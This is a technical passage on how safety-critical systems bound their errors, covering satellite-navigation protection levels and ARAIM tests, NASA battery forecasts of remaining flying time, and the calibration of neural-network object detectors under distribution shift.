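The chance of exceeding the 8-metre bound is very sensitive to σ. If the true value is 1.8 metres instead of 1.5, σ has been underestimated by one sixth, the bound is only 4.4 standard deviations wide, and the chance of exceeding it is 9 × 10⁻⁶, about ninety times the chance calculated with 1.5 metres.

Even a correct σ is not enough if large errors are more common than a normal distribution implies. Suppose that 99% of errors come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.45 metres and 1% from one with a standard deviation of 4 metres, perhaps because of occasional reflected signals. The overall standard deviation is still 1.5 metres, and about 95% of errors are within 3 metres, so an ordinary accuracy test would show nothing unusual. But the chance of an error beyond 8 metres is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁴, or about 4,500 times the allowed risk.

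Engineers guard against this by overbounding, which means replacing the real error distribution with a simpler one that is at least as pessimistic. Under the original definition, from 2000, the bounding distribution must assign at least as much probability as the real one to errors beyond any given size, both positive and negative. The bound must also hold when errors are added together, because the position error combines the errors of many signals. According to the review in *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the original method is valid only for symmetric errors with a single peak and no bias, conditions that real satellite errors often don't meet. Later methods use a pair of distributions, one shifted to each side.

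Overbounding makes the protection level larger than necessary. To cover the mixed errors above at every size, a normal distribution needs a standard deviation of 4 metres, which gives a protection level of 21 metres. The exact distribution would give 17.7 metres. Li and colleagues reduce this excess with a bound that follows a normal distribution in the tails and the more sharply peaked Cauchy distribution near the centre. For symmetric simulated errors, it reduced the average vertical protection level by 15% compared with a single normal bound. For asymmetric errors, it reduced the level by 21% and 47% compared with two existing methods.

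### Integrity against availability

A larger protection level makes hazardous misleading information less likely but exceeds the alert limit more often. The EU-U.S. Working Group C ARAIM Technical Subgroup simulated this trade-off for LPV-200 approaches using GPS and Galileo together. The table shows the share of the world between 70° north and 70° south where the approach would be available at least 99.5% of the time, assuming a 10⁻⁴ probability of a constellation-wide fault.

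| Assumed σ of satellite range error | 24 satellites in each constellation | 23 satellites in each constellation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 100% | 88% |
| 0.75 m | 100% | 86% |
| 1 m | 99% | 81% |
| 1.5 m | 88% | 38% |
| 2 m | 3% | 0% |

At the time, the smallest value that GPS satellites broadcast for this error was 2.4 metres, although the measured error was about 1 metre or less. At 2.4 metres, the approach would have been unavailable almost everywhere. A provider can improve availability by committing to a smaller figure, but it needs years of records to support one, and the example with 1.8 metres shows what happens if the figure is too small. Coverage also depends on the assumed probability of a common cause. With 23 satellites in each constellation and σ = 1 metre, lowering that probability from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ raises coverage from 81% to 100%.

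Choosing the thresholds involves a similar trade-off. Lower thresholds catch smaller faults and so shrink the protection level, but they also cause more false alarms, which can interrupt an approach. The textbook chapter *GNSS Integrity and Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM)* describes a trade-off between integrity and both availability and continuity, the ability to complete an operation without interruption.

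### From runways to lanes

For a road vehicle, the alert limit must be small enough to keep the car inside its lane. Reid and colleagues at Ford considered a passenger car 2.1 metres wide in a US freeway lane 3.6 metres wide, which leaves 0.75 metres on each side, or 0.72 after an allowance for curves. Reserving part of that for errors in the car's heading leaves a lateral alert limit of 0.57 metres for position. On local streets, which are narrower and have sharper turns, the limit is 0.29 metres, less than a hundredth of the vertical limit for LPV-200.

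They derived the allowed risk from a goal of making driving about a hundred times safer, roughly as safe per mile as commercial flight, which means 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile. They assumed that one failure in a hundred causes a fatal crash, which allows 2 × 10⁻⁸ failures per mile, and split these equally between the self-driving system and the rest of the vehicle. Within the self-driving system, they allotted 10⁻⁹ failures per mile to localization, which is working out where the car is. At speeds of 10 to 85 mph, this is 1 to 8.5 failures per hundred million hours, and they adopted the stricter limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour. They based the one-in-a-hundred assumption on crashes reported to the police and consider it accurate only to within a factor of ten.

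For normally distributed errors, a risk of 10⁻⁸ corresponds to 5.73 standard deviations. A limit of 0.29 metres therefore requires a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, while GPS alone is accurate to between 1 and 5 metres under an open sky. Correction services can make satellite positioning accurate to centimetres in good conditions, but Reid and colleagues concluded that no single technology met the requirements in all weather, road and traffic conditions. Ford's research cars combined satellite positioning with lidar, radar, cameras and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. But Yan and colleagues point out that if the calculation combining the sensors omits a dependence between them, the stated uncertainty can be systematically too small, even when the position happens to be accurate.

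Streets also degrade the signals themselves. According to Lee and colleagues, the error is limited when a receiver picks up both the direct signal and its reflection, but it can be arbitrarily large when a building blocks the direct signal and only the reflection arrives. Correction services do not help in either case, because the error depends on the car's exact position. One row of tall buildings can also affect several signals at once, so the faults are correlated.

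Since these conditions depend on the surroundings, a vehicle can anticipate them. Lee and colleagues traced signal paths through three-dimensional city maps, allowed for different lanes and surrounding vehicles, and predicted the protection level along each road. A car with such a map can take another route, or prepare to rely on its other sensors before it reaches a bad stretch. In field tests in two cities, the predicted protection level was never smaller than the one the receiver calculated on the spot. The tests compared two bounds, so they do not show that either covered the actual error.

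### A test in Hong Kong's streets

*Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts ARAIM to a car that combines satellite signals with inertial sensors over a moving window of 15 seconds. The system has six layers. The first two reject signals that disagree with one another or with the position predicted from the car's motion. The third checks the signals again after the position fix, and if it finds an outlier, it removes that signal and declares the protection level invalid for that second. The fourth performs solution separation and calculates the protection level, the fifth issues warnings, and the sixth compares the protection level with the alert limit. When the protection level is unavailable, the car still receives a position, marked as having no protection level.

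Vehicle tests on two routes compared the results with those from a much more accurate reference system. The allowed risk was 10⁻⁷ per calculation, and the alert limits were 15 metres horizontally and 30 metres vertically.

| | Main road route (21.8 km) | Dense city centre (4.5 km) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites at least 15° above the horizon | 18–20 | 35–36 |
| Signals used, on average | 15.6 | 11.7 |
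| Average horizontal protection level | 12.9 m | 26.0 m |
| Largest horizontal error with a valid protection level | 11.7 m | 56.5 m |
| Errors within a valid protection level | 100% | 100% |
| Position available, horizontal | 87.7% | 20.8% |
| Position available, vertical | 98.7% | 73.3% |

In the city centre the horizontal position was unavailable 79% of the time. Of 1,493 seconds, 231 had no position at all, 21 had a position without a valid protection level, and 930 had a protection level of 15 metres or more. The system was right to withdraw the position when the error was 56 metres. But the typical horizontal error was about 5 metres, so many of the withdrawn positions were probably accurate enough. The older method, RAIM with satellite signals alone, had an average horizontal protection level of 193 metres there and was never available.

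Even an alert limit of 15 metres is far too loose for lane keeping. On the main road route, availability fell to 3.5% with a limit of 10 metres, and it would almost certainly have been zero with Ford's limit of 0.57 metres.

The 100% in the table is weaker evidence than it looks because the errors changed slowly, so consecutive seconds were not independent tests. Hu and colleagues estimate that the drives contained only 9 to 44 independent samples, depending on the route and direction. With so few samples, a run with no failures only rules out failure rates above roughly 7% to 32%, far above the target of 10⁻⁷. They describe the result as a consistency check that does not validate the target.

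Slowly changing errors also made the system's estimate of σ too small. On the main road route, the position was off by an average of about 7 metres to the north, probably because of uncorrected signal delays in the upper atmosphere. Because the model treated errors as independent from one second to the next, 79% of horizontal errors exceeded three of its standard deviations, compared with 0.27% for a normal distribution. The protection level still bounded the error because it included terms for faults and a 2-metre allowance for bias in each signal. Those additions reduced availability from 93% to 87.7%.

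In another run, Hu and colleagues added artificial errors of up to 80 metres to some GPS signals. The early layers removed the large single jumps. When the errors differed from satellite to satellite, the system took six seconds to respond, but the position error never exceeded a valid protection level.

The assumed fault rates are harder to defend. Hu and colleagues took them from the EU-US report, where the probability that a satellite is faulty is 10⁻⁵, and treated faults as independent. Reflections from buildings are far more common. In the city centre the second layer rejected 182 of 14,938 signals, or 1.2%, about a thousand times the assumed rate, although not every rejection was a fault. The screening layers must therefore remove most of these errors, but the calculation omits the risk that they remove the wrong signal. A fault that began earlier in the 15-second window may also be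 partly hidden, because it has already affected the position used for comparison. The 10⁻⁷ risk applies to each calculation. At one per second, it could add up to 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, though correlation between seconds makes the true total lower; Ford's target was 10⁻⁸.

### When a bound deserves the name

Interest in such bounds has spread beyond satellite navigation. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (Saleh, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that mobile network standards now include an integrity framework for positioning. It also cites a requirement for locating pedestrians and other vulnerable road users with an alert limit of 0.4 metres and a time-to-alert of one second.

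*Beyond Dead Reckoning* (Saad Saoud, Rakha and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers should not call a number a protection level until they have shown how often it covers the error, how often the system wrongly reports that it is safe, and how quickly the system gives a warning. Until then, the paper calls the number a "candidate conservative bound". It focuses on road tunnels, where a car loses satellite signals and would depend on cameras, its own motion sensors and an optical fibre that detects vibrations from traffic. The errors of these combined sensors may be correlated and far from normally distributed. The paper proposes four stages of evidence: replayed recordings, controlled tests, trials in traffic and long-term monitoring. It would allow claims about integrity risk only at the last stage. It reports no experiments.

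By this standard, the bounds from Hong Kong are still candidates. The standard is strict, since confirming 10⁻⁸ failures an hour by driving alone would take hundreds of millions of hours. Instead of such tests, aviation has years of satellite records and a ground system that can revise the assumed error sizes and fault rates, but no comparable record exists for signal reflections in each street.

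A car can still act on a candidate bound. Saad Saoud and colleagues propose a rule under which the car drives normally while the bound is below the alert limit and all checks pass. If the bound grows too large or a sensor drops out, the car enters a degraded mode, in which it might leave wider margins. It switches to a fallback if the bound is invalid or if the system may have confused the car with another vehicle. When the car leaves the tunnel and satellite signals return, the first position may be precise but wrong, so the signals must agree with the predicted position several times in a row before the car uses them again.

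## Electric aircraft that predict when the battery will run out

A battery forecast predicts when an electric aircraft will no longer be able to fly safely, whereas a protection level bounds an error that exists now. Since 2010, NASA researchers have developed such forecasts with the Edge 540, a remotely piloted one-third-scale model of an aerobatic plane. It has a wingspan of 2.5 metres, weighs 21.5 kg and runs on four lithium-polymer battery packs.

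Predicting when an aircraft's battery will run out is part of prognostics and health management, which uses forecasts of a machine's remaining life to plan repairs or change how it operates. A purely reactive system would land the aircraft when the battery voltage fell below a limit. That warning comes late, because the voltage declines slowly for most of a flight and then drops steeply. About 90% of the available charge is gone when the steep drop begins, according to *Performance of Two Battery Prognostic Applications used by Two Octocopters* (Hogge, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024).

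### End of discharge and remaining useful life

End of discharge is the time when a battery reaches the limit below which it can't safely support the flight. *Online Prediction of Battery Discharge and Estimation of Parasitic Loads* (Bole, Daigle and Gorospe, 2014) sets this limit at 17 volts per pack, because discharging the cells further risks damage or catastrophic failure. Later tests of the Edge set it at 30% of full charge, which leaves enough energy for two aborted landings. Remaining useful life here means the minutes left until end of discharge in a single flight, though engineers also use the term for slower processes, such as the months until a battery has permanently lost a fifth of its capacity.

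Unlike a fuel tank, a battery loses capacity as it ages. It also drains faster as it empties, because its voltage falls and the motor must draw more current to get the same power. A motor that needs 1,500 watts draws 37.5 amperes at 40 volts and 44 amperes at 34 volts. Carrying a large reserve is impractical because batteries hold little energy for their weight.

### From voltage readings to a distribution

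The forecast needs a model of the battery, an estimate of its present state, and a range of possible future loads. Saha, Koshimoto and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting Battery Life for Electric UAVs*, model the voltage as a theoretical value minus three losses:

V = E₀ − ΔE₁ − ΔE₂ − ΔE₃.

The first loss comes from resistance to ions moving through the battery, and the second from the energy needed to start the chemical reactions. The third comes from the depletion of reactants at the electrodes. It is small at first but grows exponentially, which causes the steep drop at the end.

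Sensors on the aircraft measure voltage and current, but not these losses or the remaining charge. Saha and colleagues estimate these hidden values with a particle filter. Each particle is one possible set of hidden values, with a weight that represents its probability. At every time step, the filter updates each particle using the battery model, adds random noise, and calculates the voltage the battery would have with those values. It then gives more weight to particles whose calculated voltage is close to the measured one. Most such filters then copy the high-weight particles and drop the low-weight ones.

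Suppose three equally weighted particles put the charge at 60%, 50% and 40%, which would give voltages of 19.4, 19.0 and 18.6. The sensor reads 19.15 volts, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 0.2 volts. The new weights are 37%, 61% and 2%, and the weighted average charge is 53.5%. A real filter uses many more particles. Saha and colleagues also included two constants of the battery model in each particle, so the filter adjusted the model to the individual battery during the flight. The adjustment took time, and forecasts made before the thirteenth minute were unreliable.

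The future load on the battery depends on the flight plan. Bole and colleagues calculate the power from airspeed, acceleration and angle of climb. By their formula, level flight takes about 1,260 watts at 23 metres per second and 1,920 at 29, so flying 26% faster takes 52% more power. Because the pilot and the weather also affect the load, they add a band of 30% above and below the calculated power.

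The software then runs the battery model forward from the estimated state, under each possible load, until the simulated battery reaches its limit. The resulting times form the distribution of remaining useful life. Later versions for the Edge replace the particle filter with an unscented Kalman filter, which uses a few deliberately chosen points instead of many random ones and needs much less computation. They simulate only three loads, the lowest, middle and highest power in the band.

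### When to turn back

Suppose the battery is forecast to last 12 more minutes, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and the flight home takes 8 minutes, including the landing. If the forecast error follows a normal distribution, the battery has a 2.3% chance of running out on the way, because 8 minutes is two standard deviations below the forecast. If the standard deviation were 1 minute, 8 minutes would be four standard deviations below the forecast, and the chance would be about 0.003%.

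An operator who accepts a risk of 0.1% needs a margin of 3.09 standard deviations, so the aircraft should turn back when the expected time left falls to

8 + 3.09 × 2 = 14.2 minutes.

With a standard deviation of 1 minute, the aircraft could wait until 11.1 minutes. The threshold rule p > C/H gives a limit of 0.1% if losing the aircraft would be 1,000 times as bad as cutting the flight short.

When the aircraft is flying away from its base, delaying the turn back raises the risk of running out quickly, because each minute uses a minute of battery and adds about a minute to the return. One minute after the turning point, 13.2 minutes of battery are left for a 9-minute return, and the chance of running out has risen from 0.1% to 1.8%. If the forecast is one minute too optimistic, turning back when it shows 14.2 minutes left carries a risk of 0.5% instead of 0.1%.

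The return time is also uncertain because the wind may change. If the return time has a standard deviation of 1 minute, independent of the battery error, the combined standard deviation is 2.2 minutes and the turning point moves to 14.9. In practice the two errors may be linked, since gusty weather can both slow the aircraft and raise its power use.

These results depend on the shape of the distribution. If the time left varies inversely with power, the 30% band alone gives a standard deviation of about 2 minutes around an expected 12 minutes. But the shortest time it allows is 9.2 minutes, so software that treated the band as a hard limit would calculate zero chance of the battery running out during an 8-minute return. In the sample flight that Bole and colleagues plotted, power briefly left the band during takeoff and landing, although total energy use stayed well inside it.

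### How engineers score the forecasts

A two-minute forecast error is harmless at the start of a flight but dangerous near the end. The alpha-lambda score therefore limits the error to a fraction, alpha, of the time actually left. Lambda specifies how far into the remaining life the forecast must reach this accuracy. Saha and colleagues set alpha to 10% and lambda to one half, counted from the first forecast, a choice they described as arbitrary.

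They fastened the Edge to the ground and ran its propeller through the stages of a typical flight. The software made forecasts at 13, 15, 17 and 19 minutes, and the battery reached its limit at 21.85 minutes. Across 100 repetitions, the predictions as a group were within 10% when about 4.5 minutes remained. Landing takes 2 minutes, so the pilot would have had about 2.5 minutes to spare. However, all 100 repetitions appear to use the same discharge, so they show how much the filter's random sampling changes the answer, but not how well the method works on another battery or flight.

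A symmetrical limit also treats both kinds of error alike, although overestimating the time left can destroy the aircraft and underestimating it only shortens the flight. For later flight tests, Kulkarni, Hogge and Quach allowed no overestimate and an underestimate of up to 40% (*Remaining Flying Time Prediction Implementing Battery Prognostics Framework for Electric UAV's*). If 5 minutes were left, any forecast between 3 and 5 minutes would pass. Typical errors were within 20% in either direction, so they tuned the forecast to underestimate and set the lower limit wide enough to allow for this.

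These scores evaluate a single predicted time. They do not test whether the distribution is well calibrated, for example whether the battery lasts past the lower end of a 90% interval as often as it should. The turn-back rule depends on calibration at a probability of 0.1%, and confirming that figure directly would take about 3,000 flights without a failure.

### The two-minute alarm

*Verification of Prognostic Algorithms to Predict Remaining Flying Time* (Hogge, Bole and colleagues, 2018) reports the most thorough ground tests. The researchers tested an alarm that should sound two minutes before the weakest battery falls to 30% charge. They strapped the Edge down in a test chamber, and an operator in another room used a radio to control the throttle, following a set sequence of propeller speeds until the display showed 28%. After the batteries had rested for about an hour, the researchers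 used the batteries' voltage to measure the remaining charge separately. In some runs, they also switched on a resistor to drain extra current.

| Requirement, for at least 90% of cases | Result |
|---|---|
| Alarm no later than 2 minutes before 30% charge | 35 of 36 runs (97%) |
| Alarm no earlier than 3 minutes before | 23 of 36 runs (64%) |
| Final charge estimate within 5% | 140 of 144 battery readings (97%) |

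The alarm met the safety requirement but failed the requirement meant to prevent needlessly short flights. Most of the early alarms came a little over a minute before the two-minute mark, which was only slightly outside their limit. Early alarms also add risk, because shorter flights mean more takeoffs and landings for the same work.

The results looked better in an earlier report on 26 runs from 2014, *Verification of a Remaining Flying Time Prediction System for Small Electric Aircraft* (Hogge, Bole and colleagues, 2015), which found only one alarm outside the limits. The researchers later discovered that they had measured the batteries' capacity from fast discharges, when the method required a slow one. They corrected the values and added ten runs in 2015. By then the batteries had aged, and with the year-old capacity values some alarms came late. New capacity measurements removed all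 but one of the late alarms, but many of the later runs now produced alarms that were too early.

The 2018 paper suggests ageing as a cause, since the batteries were close to the 20% loss of capacity at which the manufacturer considers them worn out. The software could not track this loss by itself, so the team began remeasuring each battery's capacity after every ten recharges. Ageing is a distribution shift inside a single component, because the calibration was made for a newer battery. Another possible cause is that the slow test did not measure the battery's internal resistance well.

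The first row of the table is also weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers timed each alarm against the moment when the software's own charge estimate reached 30%, so an error in that estimate could go unnoticed. A separate check against the resting voltage allowed an error of 5 percentage points. If a flight takes the battery from full to 30% in 15 minutes, that error equals about 1.1 minutes of flying, more than half of the warning time. One late alarm in 36 is also compatible with a true late-alarm rate as high as 12%.

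### Gusts, cold days and deep discharges

Early flights introduced errors that were absent in the chamber. Gusts and difficulty trimming the aircraft raised the current, and the alarm came too late. Hogge and colleagues then multiplied the airspeed in the drag calculation by 1.09. This made the alarm sound earlier on every flight, calm or gusty, but did not estimate the uncertainty caused by the wind.

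*Flight Tests of a Remaining Flying Time Prediction System* describes a series of test flights, half of which included a simulated fault. The pilot switched on a bank of resistors at a set time. The software received no notice, but it could detect the extra load by comparing the current leaving the batteries with the current reaching the motors. In one ground run with a 5.5-ohm resistor, the software quickly estimated the resistance correctly and immediately shortened its forecast of remaining flying time. The method uses ordinary fault detection to update the forecast before the fault endangers the flight.

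In the 2024 report, Hogge, Kulkarni and colleagues tested two battery models on two octocopters, drones with eight propellers. One model represented the battery as a simple electrical circuit and the other represented its chemistry. Both estimated the energy left at landing to within about 10% to 15%. The chemistry model was more detailed but not clearly more accurate, and its equations sometimes failed when a term came too close to zero.

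Deep discharges made the estimates much worse. On five short flights with the second drone, the circuit model's error ranged from −2.6 to 1.2 percentage points, but on a set of 16 flights that included deeper discharges, the largest error was 31.6 points. The researchers had fitted the models at room temperature, and the models tended to overestimate the voltage on days below about 21 °C. The drones' current also had more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, although the predicted end of discharge did not show this pattern in the flight they examined.

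### Which uncertainty dominates

In *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Autonomous Flight System Tracking and Health Monitoring* (2021), Corbetta, Kulkarni and colleagues sort the sources of uncertainty into the model, the computing method, the measurements and the inputs, which include future weather and route changes. They find the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty less useful for long-term forecasts.

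Sensor noise was minor for the Edge, whose current sensors were accurate enough to identify the simulated faults easily. An earlier study that Hogge and colleagues cite found that the forecast was more sensitive to the future load than to random error in the battery model, and concluded that engineers could set that error to zero with little effect.

Uncertainty about the rest of the flight matters most when deciding whether to turn back, while uncertainty about the battery's state can matter most for the final alarm. With 12 minutes expected, a 30% error in power changes the time left to 9.2 or 17.1 minutes, while a 5-point error in the charge, at the discharge rate assumed above, changes it by only 1.1 minutes. With 2 minutes expected, the same error in power changes the time left to 1.5 or 2.9 minutes, but the error in the charge still changes it by 1.1 minutes. The chamber tests followed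 a fixed sequence of propeller speeds, which removed most of the uncertainty about the rest of the flight. Their main remaining problem was battery ageing, which produced a consistent bias that averaging over more runs would not remove.

Better data on these errors are scarce because operators avoid running out of battery in flight. The Edge's flights ended with charge in reserve, so they gave only a minimum for how long the battery would have lasted. Ground runs avoid the danger, but they are slow and don't fully reproduce flight conditions. One of the laboratory discharges used to measure a battery takes about 50 hours, and the Edge's motors overheated in the chamber because less air flowed past them than in flight. The results also go out of date as the batteries age.

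### Choosing a route before the battery is low

Kulkarni, Schumann and Roychoudhury, in *On-board Battery Monitoring and Prognostics for Electric-Propulsion Aircraft*, connected the forecasts to a runtime monitor that checks safety rules during the flight. One rule requires the charge to stay above 30% during a ten-minute climb over a mountain. A monitor that uses only measurements cannot confirm this until the climb is over. With a forecast, the monitor can check before the climb whether enough flying time will remain.

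In a simulation of this choice for the Edge, the direct route covered 26.5 km and climbed 1,400 metres over a mountain, while a level route around it covered 32 km. The aircraft had to arrive with at least 3,000 seconds of flying time left. At the start, the forecasts showed that it could do so on the mountain route or on the detour at either 40 or 60 knots, though the 60-knot detour was risky. After 400 seconds, just before the routes separated, only the 40-knot detour still met the requirement. The charge level alone would not have shown this until after the aircraft had committed to a route.

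In the reported real flight, a tethered octocopter still landed reactively. It requested permission to land after its voltage had stayed below 14.2 volts for more than ten seconds. The software calculated the remaining useful life throughout the flight, but this forecast did not trigger the landing.

Air taxis would need such forecasts while carrying passengers, and there is less experience to base them on. *The Evolving Paradigm of Reliability Engineering for Complex Systems*, the 2026 review, calls this a "zero-sample" problem because nobody has historical data on air-taxi traffic or the weather between tall buildings. It also warns that physical models become less reliable in unfamiliar conditions, such as the transition between vertical and forward flight in a city. The Edge's 30% reserve is an example of the behavioral limits the review recommends, but the aircraft can maintain that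 reserve only as accurately as it can estimate its remaining charge.

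## Runway and road perception

Engineers estimate the errors of a neural network that finds vehicles in camera images from the network's outputs, from several versions of the network, or from how closely an image resembles the training data. They have no equation for these errors comparable to the voltage equation behind NASA's battery forecasts or the signal geometry that a satellite receiver uses.

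### Measuring a network's uncertainty

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) surveys the methods in use. Five common ones differ in how much computation they need and in the kind of uncertainty they capture.

| Method | Training | Work per image | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | One network | One pass | Total, without separating the kinds |
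| Ensemble | M networks | M passes | Aleatoric and epistemic |
| Dropout sampling | One network | S passes | Both, but the epistemic part is often too small |
| Predicted variances | One network | One pass | Aleatoric |
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | One network and a model of its features | One pass and a short check | Epistemic |

A classifier gives each class a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest is the usual confidence score. Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures how evenly the probability is spread across the classes, and for two classes it ranges from 0 to 1 bit. Neither measure shows why the classifier is uncertain. An output of 50% bin and 50% child may mean that the shape is too blurred for anyone to identify, or that the network has never seen a shape like it.

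An ensemble helps separate these cases. Engineers train several networks, often five, from different random starting values and average their outputs. The epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged output minus the average entropy of the individual outputs. If two networks both assign a 50% probability to a child being present, both entropies are 1 bit and the epistemic uncertainty is zero. If one assigns 99% and the other 1%, the average is also 50%, but the individual entropies are 0.08 bits each, which leaves 0.92 bits of epistemic uncertainty. But as Young's proofs showed, agreement does not establish that the networks have learned to interpret the situation.

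Dropout sampling imitates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't rely too much on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. If they leave it on, each pass over an image uses a slightly different variant of the network, and the spread of the answers serves as an estimate of uncertainty. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, these variants all stay close to one solution, so their answers tend to differ too little on images far from the training data.

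For a quantity such as distance, a network can predict a variance σ² along with its estimate μ. A common training rule minimises

(y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ²,

where y is the correct value. If the estimate is 2 metres off, the penalty is 2.0 with σ = 1, 1.2 with σ = 2 and 1.5 with σ = 4. The rule thus favours a stated error close to the real one. The network learns these variances from its training examples, so they describe the noise in familiar scenes.

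*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) uses predicted variances in a system that locates an aircraft approaching a runway. A network finds key points on the runway in a camera image and predicts a variance for each, and the system calculates the aircraft's position from them. It then uses a version of RAIM, the satellite navigation integrity check, to reject faulty outputs. The check compares the points with one another, so it could miss an error that shifts them all consistently.

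Detectors of unfamiliar inputs often use a network's internal features, the numbers it computes from an image before choosing a class. Engineers model how these features are distributed across the training images, and the detector flags a new image if its features fall in a sparse region. Gillis and Trappenberg rate the best of these detectors about as highly as ensembles, which need far more computation.

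*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues against building out-of-distribution detectors on networks trained to classify familiar inputs, because they can flag a familiar image that is ambiguous and miss an unfamiliar one that the network confidently misclassifies. For example, a network trained only to tell cars from trucks might give a cow on the runway much the same features as a truck.

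It is also unclear which inputs a detector should reject. A driving system should handle light mist, but fog that hides the whole road leaves nothing to classify. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) notes that researchers have no universal boundary between these two cases.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises how far a network's confidence departs from its accuracy. Engineers sort its outputs into bins by confidence and calculate

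ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a detector produces 100 detections.

| Average confidence | Detections | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.10 |
| 95% | 20 | 16 | 80% | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.06. The most confident detections have the largest gap but the smallest weight, because they are the fewest.

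Adding low-confidence detections can greatly reduce the ECE. If the detector also outputs 900 boxes with 5% confidence, and 45 of them are correct, the ECE falls to 0.006, although the other 100 detections are as overconfident as before. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) limit this effect in *Query2Uncertainty* by discarding detections below a minimum confidence. They calculate the ECE with minimums from 5% to 60% and average the results.

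Objects that the detector misses entirely have no confidence score, so the ECE does not count them. This matters at night, as Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) found in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* They trained five detectors on clear daytime road scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Fog hardly affected average precision, a score that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections, but darkness cut it by 50% to 63%.

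For one of the best detectors, YOLO11m, the score fell from 0.68 to 0.32 at night, while the expected calibration error (ECE) improved slightly, from 0.021 to 0.014. The pedestrian results help explain this. About 75% of its pedestrian detections were correct by day and 74% at night, but the share of pedestrians it missed rose from 45% to 64%. A planner that slows down when confidence is low would get no signal about the pedestrians the detector missed.

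The overall night score also weights four classes equally, even though the night images contained only 57 buses and 22 trucks. YOLO11m's score fell by 35% for pedestrians and 22% for cars.

Some runtime monitors do not depend on confidence scores. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes monitors that check whether a detected box has a plausible position and shape, or whether objects suddenly appear and vanish. Such a monitor could have responded to the changing labels in Tempe, but it could not respond to a pedestrian the detector never found.

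### Performance under distribution shift

Mahin and colleagues also found that differences in accuracy between detectors do not always match differences in calibration. Faster R-CNN kept the largest share of its clear-weather accuracy, but its ECE was 0.20 in clear weather and 0.28 in rain. DETR's ECE rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night.

Ensembles usually do best when the task is to classify a whole image. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested several methods on small photographs, some of them severely corrupted. Separately trained ensembles had the best accuracy and calibration throughout. With dropout sampling, accuracy fell from 94% to 58% under corruption and the ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.25. BatchEnsemble, which needs fewer computing resources because its members share most of their weights, did worse than a full ensemble. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute this to its members being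 almost identical, which leaves little disagreement to measure.

Three-dimensional object detection gave the opposite result. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested a camera-based detector on nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. The calibration error was 8.6% for a single network and 9.1% for an ensemble of six, which was also less accurate. Each member of the ensemble produced its own boxes, and the software that decided which boxes referred to the same object often merged those of neighbouring traffic cones and barriers.

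Labelling every pixel of a road scene avoids this matching problem, which may be why ensembles do better at that task. *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) found that ensembles often had lower calibration errors on corrupted images than its own, less computationally demanding method.

Predicted variances described errors in a box's position much better than the ensemble did. Averaged over all confidence levels, the stated and actual coverage of the intervals differed by 4.4 percentage points with predicted variances and 28.9 with the ensemble. On images corrupted by effects such as snow or excess brightness, the gap for predicted variances rose only to 5.1 points. These figures, too, include only objects that the detector found.

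Engineers can also correct confidence scores after training. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs (logits) by a constant, T, before softmax. With logits of 2 and 0, a T of 2 lowers the confidence from 88% to 73%. Engineers choose T using data from familiar conditions, so it cannot adjust to new ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for Earth observation and found that temperature scaling left the expected calibration error (ECE) under heavy cloud at 0.40.

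When Beemelmanns and colleagues tested the camera detector, the best conventional correction reduced the calibration error from 8.6% to 3.0% on normal images and from 13.0% to 7.4% on corrupted images. Adjusting the correction for unfamiliar features lowered the error on corrupted images only slightly further, to 7.2%. The adjustment helped more when they trained the detector on images from Boston and tested it on images from Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1% to 3.6%.

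*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested predictions of quantities such as concrete strength and engine life instead of images. On familiar data, 95% intervals from ensembles and from dropout sampling contained the correct value 96% of the time. Under the most severe shifts, this fell to 60% for ensembles and 65% for dropout sampling, with a range of 40% to 75% across 11 methods. Tuning the methods more carefully on familiar data did not reliably help.

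Even then, the ensemble's intervals tended to be wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65. A vehicle may therefore still be able to use an ensemble to rank situations by risk when the ensemble's probabilities are wrong, but the threshold rule p > C/H requires accurate probabilities.

### From a safety requirement to a runway detector

In *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, an extended version of a 2024 conference paper, Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues argue that an uncertainty measure has meaning only in how the rest of the system uses it. They tested this view on a Boeing system that warns pilots before landing about vehicles on the runway, and on a driving system.

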